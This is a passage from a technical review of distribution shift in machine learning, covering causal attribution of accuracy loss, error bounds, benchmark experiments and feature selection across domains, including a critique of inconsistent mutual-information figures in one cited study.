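Their method therefore requires a causal graph, and divides the change in the model's loss among the graph's mechanisms. For any set of mechanisms, they consider a hypothetical domain in which those mechanisms have their target form and all others keep their source form. The product of the mechanisms gives the joint distribution for this domain, and they estimate the model's loss in it by reweighting source cases. They then calculate each mechanism's Shapley value, a game-theoretic way to share a joint payoff among players. Here it is the average amount that changing the mechanism adds to the loss, over every order in which the mechanisms could change.

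In the well example, the two changes can be made in either order. The extra drinkers add 10.1 points if they come first and 22.1 if they come second, so the share for P(X) is the average, 16.1. The filter adds 8 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so the share for P(Y|X) is 14. This splits the 12 joint points equally between the two changes. The shares add up to the total of 30.1, and the share for a mechanism that has not changed is always zero. A share can also be negative, since some changes make prediction easier.

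If the graph is wrong, the shares still add up to the total loss but don't describe what happened. With the correct graph for the epidemic, Y→X, the method attributes all three points of lost accuracy to P(Y). With the arrow reversed, it would attribute 2.2 points to P(X) and 0.8 to P(Y|X), and a developer might look for a change in how doctors diagnose the infection. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, reversing the arrow also spread the loss over both mechanisms.

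Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that the age distribution differed. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and they attributed 0.0108 of this to age. Training with more older patients improved performance in the South by 10.8% and shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The attribution to age is convincing because they created that shift themselves. The attribution of the rest depends on a graph that earlier researchers had partly inferred from the same database.

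In a second study, of tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to P(X). Zhang and colleagues assumed X→Y because pathologists assign the labels by looking at the images. If they had taken Y to be the disease, which causes the tissue's appearance, the mechanisms would have been P(Y) and P(X|Y), and a difference in how hospitals stain their slides would have been a change in P(X|Y).

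Cai and colleagues rightly point out that the Shapley method of Zhang and colleagues does not deal with inputs that one domain lacks, and Zhang and colleagues are also right that a division into P(X) and P(Y|X) is coarse. Cai and colleagues can replace X with any other variable, and using Y turns their method into a test for label shift. Zhang and colleagues assume that the data include every variable in the graph.

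### How often the rule changes in tabular data

Namkoong pursued the question with Liu, Wang and Cui in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), which introduced the WhyShift benchmark of tabular datasets. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports that they suggested, based on their experiments, collecting additional input variables that make P(Y|X) more stable between domains, and that this improved accuracy in the target domain.

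Reddy and colleagues used mutual information to measure shifts in eight datasets from TableShift, another tabular benchmark. For example, I(Y;D|X) is the information that the domain gives about the label once the input is known, and it is zero only if P(Y|X) is the same in every domain. They found that all four distributions changed in every dataset, and that the measured shift was always largest for P(Y|X).

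These values need checking. A label with two classes carries at most one bit of information, or 0.69 in natural units, so I(Y;D|X) can't exceed that. Seven of the eight reported values are between 1.88 and 2.13. The four measures also have to satisfy the identity

I(X;D) + I(Y;D|X) = I(Y;D) + I(X;D|Y),

because both sides equal the information that X and Y together give about the domain. The reported values don't satisfy it. Solving for I(Y;D|X) from the other three gives very different results:

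| Dataset | I(X;D), reported | I(Y;D\|X), reported | I(Y;D\|X), from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

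On these figures, P(Y|X) changes more than P(X) in three of the eight datasets. The recalculated column is not a firm estimate either, because it includes any errors in the other three measures, but it removes the support for the claim that P(Y|X) changes more than P(X) in every dataset. Mutual information also does not measure how much accuracy a model loses, since a large change in P(Y|X) may leave the model's errors unchanged.

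A hidden common cause would produce all four changes, as the weather did at the two resorts. A domain variable with arrows into both X and Y would also produce them, even with nothing hidden. Reddy and colleagues take the presence of all four changes as a sign of hidden common causes, but it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### An error bound that pairs nearby inputs

Other work seeks an upper limit on the target error. Earlier bounds added a term for the average difference between the source and target rules, but this difference is undefined at inputs that occur in only one domain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the rules at nearby inputs instead of identical ones.

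They use optimal transport, which treats the source distribution as a pile of earth to be moved until it has the shape of the target distribution. A plan for moving the earth is scored by the amount moved times the distance. They measure covariate shift as the lowest score of any plan, plus a small entropy term. The plan also pairs source inputs with target inputs, and they measure concept shift as the average distance, across pairs, between the source distribution of labels at the source input and the target distribution of labels at the target input.

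The entropy term makes the best plan unique. If the inputs a, b and c lie one unit apart on a line, moving the source's share of a directly to c has the same transport cost as moving a to b and b to c. The two plans pair different inputs, so without a way to choose between them, the concept shift could have two values.

If the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, the bound is

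target error ≤ source error + L × covariate shift + concept shift,

where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most that its prediction can change per unit of change in the input. Other losses put further constants in front of the two shifts. The bound covers regression as well as classification, and labels may be noisy.

"Concept shift" here means something different from a change in P(Y|X), as the earlier example of the parabola y = x² shows, with source inputs uniform on [0,1] and target inputs uniform on [1,2]. Every transport plan moves the inputs by 1 on average, so the covariate shift is 1. Each plan also pairs source labels with larger target labels. The labels average 1/3 in the source and 7/3 in the target, so the concept shift is 2. For the fitted line x − 1/6, which has L = 1 and a mean absolute error of 0.06 in the source, the bound is 3.06. The true target error is 1, so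 the bound holds, but it attributes two thirds of the predicted increase in error to concept shift even though P(Y|X) is invariant. The measure agrees with the older definition when P(X) is the same in both domains, labels are free of noise and the entropy term is zero.

Noisy labels also make concept shift harder to estimate. The theory compares distributions of labels, but a dataset usually has only one label for each input, so the estimator compares single labels. Two people with a fever in the same town may differ in whether they have the infection. In the fever example, the true concept shift between two large samples from the source town is zero, but the estimator would give about 0.18. Chen and Xia prove that the error is always upwards. They also prove that it is at most the sum of two square roots, one for each domain, of the squared error that no model could avoid. In a simulation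 with a true shift of 1.0, the estimate was too high by 0.04 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, by 0.49 at 1, and by 10.3 at 10.

Their largest test on tabular data used 9,000 enzyme variants from 180 families to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure. They trained on 60 families and tested on each of the other 120. The estimated bound was usually just above the measured error and rose with it. They also calculated bounds repeatedly during training on Colored MNIST and on PACS, a set of pictures in several styles. These bounds also followed the test error, but they were much looser on PACS.

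Chen and Xia conclude that thousands of entrants to a public competition on these data failed because of a large concept shift between enzyme families. The measurements don't establish this, because changed inputs and noisy labels also raise the estimate of concept shift. The estimate's agreement with test error is also of limited use for prediction, because the estimator needs labels from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly.

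### Unmeasured variables

The changed-rule term can be large without a change in how labels are defined, such as the replacement of Sepsis-2 by Sepsis-3. In the employment model, the decomposition attributed 6.3 points to P(Y|X) because education was missing from the inputs, although employment was defined the same way in both states. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia.

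Suppose that in both West Virginia and Maryland, 80% of people with a degree have a job and 30% of people without one do, but the data don't record degrees. Consider a group of people whose recorded inputs are identical. If 30% of them have a degree in West Virginia and 60% do in Maryland, then 45% have a job in West Virginia and 60% do in Maryland. The most accurate rule for West Virginia, the source state, predicts that nobody in the group has a job, which is right 55% of the time there and 40% of the time in Maryland. Because the recorded inputs are the same in both states, the entire 15-point loss of accuracy is attributed to the changed rule.

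When the degree is added to the inputs, the best source rule predicts a job for people with a degree and no job for the rest, and it is right 73% of the time in West Virginia and 76% in Maryland. Nothing about the two states has changed, but P(Y|X) is now the same in both, so the changed-rule term is zero. The only difference left is a small gain from the change in P(X). In the real data, a model trained in West Virginia with education included reached 70% accuracy in Maryland, up from 61%, with no training data from Maryland.

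A missing variable can change P(Y|X) even if it is not a common cause of X and Y. In this example, education could be unrelated to every recorded input and still change P(Y|X), because it affects the label and its distribution differs between the states. Shapley values do not solve this problem. The method assumes that every variable is observed. If education is missing from the graph, the method attributes its effect to the mechanism of employment, and the output gives no sign that the assumption has failed.

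If adding a suspected variable makes the changed-rule term disappear, as adding the degree does, the loss can be explained without a new labelling rule. If the term remains, the rule may have changed or another variable may still be missing.

A more direct test is to apply both labelling procedures to the same cases. A hospital could ask staff from the source domain to label a sample of target patients using their full records. Systematic disagreement with the existing labels would show that the procedure had changed, even if the model's inputs omit relevant information. The metal-organic frameworks allowed this comparison because researchers had calculated each band gap by several methods. The test is harder to apply to employment because the label is a person's answer to a survey, and a second team of census workers would mostly record the same answers.

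## Experiments on whether the categories predict failure and remedy

The decompositions of Cai and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues explain a loss of accuracy after it has happened. A developer would rather know beforehand how much accuracy a model will lose and which remedy will work. Knowing the kind of shift helps with this only if shifts of the same kind behave alike. Zou and colleagues classified ten shifts by causal graph in their GeSS benchmark and tried much the same remedies on each, so their results can be used to check whether they do.

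### Ten shifts in three sciences

Five of the ten shifts occur in the simulated particle collisions. Two raise the number of background collisions from 10 to 50 or 90, and three replace the signal with a decay whose tracks curve more tightly. Two more shifts change how the band gaps of metal-organic frameworks are calculated. The last three concern drug molecules. The input is a molecule's atoms and their positions, and the label is its binding affinity, reduced to two classes. The target data differ from the source data in the molecules' size, their scaffold (core structure) or the assay (the laboratory procedure that measured the binding). Zou and colleagues classify the changes of size and scaffold as covariate shift because they assume the relation between structure and affinity stays the same. They call the change of assay concept shift because a different procedure can give a different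 affinity for the same molecule.

They trained three types of neural network and compared eleven methods at three levels of access to the target domain. Ordinary training and five methods meant to be more robust use no target data. Two more use unlabelled target inputs to match the network's representation across domains: DANN (the domain-adversarial training described earlier) and DeepCoral, which matches covariances. The other three fine-tune the ordinary model (continue its training) on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled target examples. For the band gaps they ran only eight methods, leaving out three that do not suit a continuous label.

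The table gives results for EGNN, a network whose predictions do not depend on how its input is rotated. Collision results are accuracies in per cent. Molecule results are AUCs, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Band gap results are average absolute errors, so lower is better.

| Shift | Kind | Source | Target | Target with DANN | Target with 1,000 labels |
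|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background collisions, 10 to 50 | Conditional (Xi) | 95.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Background collisions, 10 to 90 | Conditional (Xi) | 96.1 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| Signal tracks, mildest change | Conditional (Xc) | 96.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 84.9 |
| Signal tracks, larger change | Conditional (Xc) | 96.9 | 70.7 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| Signal tracks, tau decay | Conditional (Xc) | 97.2 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
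| Molecule size | Covariate | 91.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Molecule scaffold | Covariate | 84.7 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Assay | Concept | 91.7 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| Band gap, HSE06 as target | Pure concept | 0.508 | 1.099 | 1.161 | 0.625 |
| Band gap, HSE06\* as target | Pure concept | 0.624 | 0.556 | 0.570 | 0.547 |

### Severity varies within each kind

Changing the signal tracks lowered accuracy by 8, 26 and 31 points for the three target decays, which differ in how closely their tracks resemble the background. Background tracks have an average radius of about 2,700 in the benchmark's units. The source includes Z boson decays with an average radius of 58,000, while the target decays average 16,000, 8,800 and 4,000. At 4,000 the network is right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "no signal". Raising the number of background collisions to 90 lowered accuracy by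 15 points, about twice as much as the mildest change of signal, even though in theory only a change of signal alters the best rule.

The two band-gap shifts are both pure concept shifts, but one doubled the error and the other lowered it. This happened because the source labels come from three calculation methods that disagree, and the network's input describes only the material, so its prediction cannot depend on the method. On average PBE gives 2.09 electronvolts, HLE17 2.68, HSE06\* 2.95 and HSE06 3.86. For a material with exactly these values, if HSE06 is the target, the source labels are 2.09, 2.68 and 2.95. The prediction with the smallest average error is the middle value, 2.68, which is off by 0.29 on average in the source and by 1.18 in the target. If HSE06\* is the target, the source labels are 2.09, 2.68 and 3.86. The best prediction is still 2.68, but it is now off by 0.59 on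 average in the source and by only 0.27 in the target. The labelling rule changes in both cases, but in the second the new rule lies between rules already represented in the source data.

### Which remedies worked

As expected for pure concept shift, unlabelled data made little difference. With HSE06 as the target, DANN changed the error by less than 6% in each of the three networks, raising it in one and lowering it in two. Fine-tuning on 1,000 HSE06 labels cut the error by 43 to 49%.

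Labels helped less where there was little to correct. With HSE06\* as the target, fine-tuning EGNN on 100 labels raised the error from 0.556 to 0.629. Fine-tuning on 100 labels worsened EGNN's target performance in eight of the ten shifts. Zou and colleagues link this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that adapts to a few new examples loses what it learned from many old ones.

The change of assay is also a concept shift, but 1,000 labels raised the AUC by only 0.6 points. Zou and colleagues suggest that labels help most when the overall distribution of labels has changed, which it hardly had here, and that the inputs may have changed as well. The change of assay may also combine many different changes. The source molecules come from 307 assays, and if the target molecules are as varied, the network has no single new rule to learn.

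Unlabelled data helped most with the signal tracks. For the second decay in the table, DANN raised accuracy by 7 points with EGNN, and by 6 and 4 with the other two networks. Unlabelled data do not determine a conditional shift in general. They probably helped here partly because about 44% of events contain the signal in both domains, so matching the representations did not force errors as it does when label proportions differ. But matching lowered source accuracy from 96.9% to 90.1%. For the tau decay, EGNN gained 2 points in the target and lost 16 in the source.

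Knowing that D points into Xc would not have been enough to choose DANN, because DeepCoral also matches representations but gained less than a point with EGNN on each of the three decays. Fine-tuning on 1,000 labels for the second decay raised accuracy by 6 points with EGNN but lowered it by 3 points with DGCNN.

With more background collisions, DANN did no better than ordinary training, and with DGCNN it lost almost 4 points at a pileup level of 90. Zou and colleagues suggest that, because the shift affects only Xi, the unlabelled events may contain too little information about how to recognise the signal. They also suggest that the networks, which are sensitive to shapes, may perform poorly when the number of tracks changes. They cannot test the two explanations separately without destroying the physical meaning of the data.

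GroupDRO, one of the methods that use no target data, gives extra weight to the group of source examples on which the model currently performs worst. For the signal tracks, the groups were the five source decays, and the method usually helped a little. For example, it raised EGNN's accuracy on the second target decay from 70.7% to 72.6%. For the background collisions, Zou and colleagues grouped events by their number of detector hits, as a stand-in for the pileup level, and accuracy at a pileup level of 90 fell from 81.0% to 75.7%. They conclude that such methods work to the extent that differences between the source groups resemble the difference between source and target, which the kind of shift does not determine.

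### Kinds assigned from background knowledge

In this benchmark, only the collisions have conditional shift and only the molecules have covariate shift, so differences in results between these kinds of shift may be due to the datasets. None of the eleven methods uses importance weights, so the results don't test the standard remedy for covariate shift.

The small gains in particular deserve caution, because Zou and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on labelled target data. For the signal tracks, they used 4,475 labelled events for this, over four times as many as the largest fine-tuning set. They tuned even the methods that nominally use no target data this way, and for most of those they could pick the best of three or four settings, whereas ordinary training had no such setting to choose.

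Zou and colleagues assigned the kinds of shift based on what they know about how the data arise, without testing the invariances. In the molecule-size data, about 7% of labels are negative in the source and 26% in the target, so P(Y) changed. P(X|Y) must also have changed, because AUC fell from about 91 to 65. AUC depends on how the model's scores are distributed among positive examples and among negative ones. Those distributions depend on P(X|Y) but not on P(Y), so label shift alone would have left AUC at about 91.

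Covariate shift is compatible with both figures. If structures that usually have the negative label are more common among molecules of the target's sizes, the share of negative labels rises while P(Y|X) stays the same. A change in P(Y|X) could also produce these figures. Checking directly would require comparing P(Y|X) on inputs that occur in both domains, but a split by size leaves none.

P(Y|X) may also not be invariant here. The molecule datasets draw on the same collection of measurements, which came from hundreds of assays, and the input does not include the assay. If chemists tend to test large molecules in different assays from small ones, a change in size also brings a change of assay, which the benchmark itself classifies as a concept shift.

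Even a score on source data can be affected by a shift. In the scaffold data, EGNN had an AUC of 94.2 on the source validation set and 84.7 on the source test set. About 5% of the validation examples and 10% of the test examples have negative labels. The two sets are evidently not random samples from one distribution, so the fall from 84.7 to 68.2 does not include the drop from 94.2 to 84.7 within the source.

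### Simulated streams with a known change

Barboza and colleagues used simulated data, so they knew which mechanism had changed. They drew three causal graphs by hand, gave each variable an equation, and generated streams of 20,000 examples. Every 2,000 examples they abruptly changed the stream, restoring the original mechanisms before each new change. The model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, and it predicted each label before learning from it. They averaged the results over ten streams for each graph and kind of change, and ran every experiment with both linear and non-linear equations.

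Changing the distribution of an input that has no causes in the graph clearly affected accuracy in only one of the three graphs. Changing how one input depends on others usually lowered accuracy, which then recovered as the tree saw new examples. Changing a common cause also lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger with non-linear equations.

Changing the label's own mechanism lowered accuracy in two of the graphs but barely affected it in the third, which has linear equations. In that graph, some of the inputs are effects of the label. Suppose a blood test agrees with a person's true infection status 99% of the time. If a filter changes how often people who drink from a well become infected, a model that follows the blood test is still right 99% of the time. But a model that depends on an effect of the label can lose accuracy when that effect changes, and accuracy in the third graph fell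 sharply when Barboza and colleagues removed the arrow from the label to one of its effects.

They also report that changing the label's mechanism did not alter the distribution of the inputs. This is odd for the third graph, where a change in the label should also change the variables it causes. They compared windows of only 200 examples, so the change may have been too small to detect.

Knowing which mechanism changed did not determine the best remedy either. Barboza and colleagues paired the tree with a detector that monitors the error rate and restarts learning from scratch when it rises. After a change in how inputs depend on each other, the detector helped in some streams, but with non-linear equations it seemed to make the immediate loss worse. They hypothesize that restarting helps when the new rule contradicts the old one for the same inputs, but that keeping the old model and adding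 to it is better when the change has only moved the examples to unfamiliar inputs. Both can happen after a change in the same mechanism, so the choice of remedy depends on how much the old and new inputs overlap as well as on the graph.

When they changed both the label's mechanism and another mechanism, accuracy fell further than with one change, and the input distribution shifted much as it had when only the other mechanism changed. They consider separating the causes of such a combined change an open problem.

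A causal graph can also provide extra training data. Barboza and colleagues inferred a graph from the first half of a record of electricity prices, used it to generate artificial examples, and trained several models on them before testing. In one test, the true labels arrived 100 examples late. One model's accuracy over the next 100 examples was 71.8% without artificial data, 80.8% with 100 artificial examples and 61.0% with 10,000. They suspect that the artificial examples reflected outdated relationships.

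### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

A cautious analyst might leave out inputs such as the effects that protected the Hoeffding tree, because the mechanisms that produce them may change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether leaving out such inputs improves prediction in new domains. They used 16 tabular prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. Each task has domains, such as groups of people of different races.

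For every task they sorted the inputs with the help of published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. An input is causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue. The wider "arguably causal" group adds inputs that plausibly but not certainly affect the label, or that the label may also affect. Anti-causal inputs are those that the label almost certainly affects. Of the 25 inputs in the diabetes task, four are causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 are arguably causal, including obesity and diet. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

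Nastl and Hardt trained many types of model on each group of inputs and tuned them on source data. In all 16 tasks, the best models using all inputs were more accurate than the best models using only causal inputs, in both the source and target domains. Restricting the inputs did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. Models using the arguably causal inputs were more accurate than those using only causal inputs and less accurate than those using all inputs, up to the margin of error. Where a task had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved target accuracy.

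Invariant risk minimization and similar methods typically scored within the range of standard models trained on the two causal selections. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from data either failed to run or chose inputs no better than those selected by hand.

The theory guarantees that a predictor that uses the label's causes has the smallest worst-case error when the target may change the mechanisms of the inputs by any amount. This guarantee requires that the data include every direct cause of the label and that the label's own mechanism stay the same. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory. They argue that real tabular data are unlikely to meet these assumptions, and that proponents of causal methods now have to produce real benchmarks on which the methods succeed.

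The epidemic example shows how a missing cause can produce their result. The data do not record why the infection spread, and the only input is fever, an effect of infection. A model restricted to causes would have no inputs and would predict that nobody is infected, so its accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%. The accuracy of a model that uses fever falls only from 88% to 85%, because an infected person tends to have a fever whatever led to the infection. The four causal inputs in the diabetes task cannot be all the causes of diabetes, so something similar may well happen there.

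Accuracy is also an indirect test of invariance, since it can fall while P(Y|X) stays the same, as in the town with more well drinkers. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore strong evidence that causal inputs were less useful in these tasks, but weaker evidence about whether P(Y|X) was invariant for those inputs.

### When leaving features out pays

In June 2026, Kostin and colleagues gave two reasons why ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The source domains may not reveal which features are invariant, and invariant features may predict a particular target poorly even when the analyst knows which features they are. One of their examples illustrates both reasons. X1 and X2 cause Y, which equals their sum plus noise. Y causes X3 and X4, which each equal Y plus noise. All the noise terms are independent with variance 1. In the target domain, the mechanisms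 of X1, X2 and X3 each add an amount t, and the mechanism of X4 is unchanged.

With all four features, the best linear model gives equal weights of one third to X1 + X2, X3 and X4. In the target, X3 is too high by t for any given Y, so the prediction is too high by t/3 and the squared error grows by t²/9. Models fitted to plentiful source data have these mean squared errors in the target:

| Features used | Target error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
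|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The two causes alone beat the full set only if t is above 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. Adding X4 lowers that threshold to 1.2. In general, if there are no hidden common causes and the label's mechanism is unchanged, the best invariant set omits only the effects of the label whose own mechanisms changed and everything downstream of them. The purely causal selections of Nastl and Hardt aim to discard all the effects, which is more than invariance requires. Their finding that anti-causal inputs help is what one would expect if many effects are stable or change only slightly. However, using the larger invariant set requires knowing which effects have changed.

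Source data may not supply that knowledge. Suppose two source domains differ only in the mean of X1. The conditional distribution of Y given any feature set that includes X1, such as the full set, is then the same in both. Invariant risk minimization therefore has nothing to remove and learns the ordinary model. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the features shared by every set that appears invariant. Here that leaves only X1, and the model that uses X1 alone has the largest error in the table for every t. Similarly, GroupDRO failed on the background collisions because the source groups did not vary in the way the target did.

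The size of the shifts in a benchmark therefore largely determines which approach performs best. In their simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best target accuracy only when the shift was strong. Colored MNIST has a strong shift by construction, because the link between colour and label reverses. The 16 tabular tasks suggest that such reversals are uncommon when the domains are ordinary groups of people. The tasks are poor evidence about a hospital that starts marking every skin lesion with ink, because none of them uses photographs and such a change is much closer to Colored MNIST.

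### Choosing between feature sets with a few labels

An analyst who does not know the size of the shift can use some target labels to choose between models. Kostin and colleagues analyse this for linear regression. Their procedure fits a model to the source data for each candidate set of features, and another to half of the target labels alone. It discards the candidates whose predictions are too far from those of the target-only model. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates and repeatedly drop any too far from the combination. If no candidate survives the first step, it returns the target-only model.

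Let Δ be the difference in target error between two candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that if source data are plentiful and the better candidate is good enough, the procedure matches that candidate once the number of target labels is somewhat above 1/Δ, up to a constant factor. The number of labels must also exceed a minimum that grows with the number of features. The procedure's guaranteed error is never worse than that of regression on the target labels alone. They also prove that with far fewer than 1/Δ labels, no method can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ.

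In the example, the choice between all four features and the set without X3 has Δ = |1/6 − t²/9|. If t is 3, Δ is 0.83 and 1/Δ is about 1. If t is 1, 1/Δ is 18, and if t is 1.2, it is 150. Many labels are necessary only when the two models are almost equally good, and a wrong choice then does little harm. Choosing between finished models also requires much less information from the labels than retraining does, which may be why fine-tuning every parameter of a network on 100 labels did so much damage in the experiments by Zou and colleagues.

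Causal knowledge shortens the list of candidate feature sets. Four features have 15 non-empty subsets, but an analyst who knows the graph and which mechanisms changed needs to consider only two, the full set and the set without X3. The analyst still needs target labels or other evidence about the size of the shift to choose between them, because the graph does not contain the value of t.
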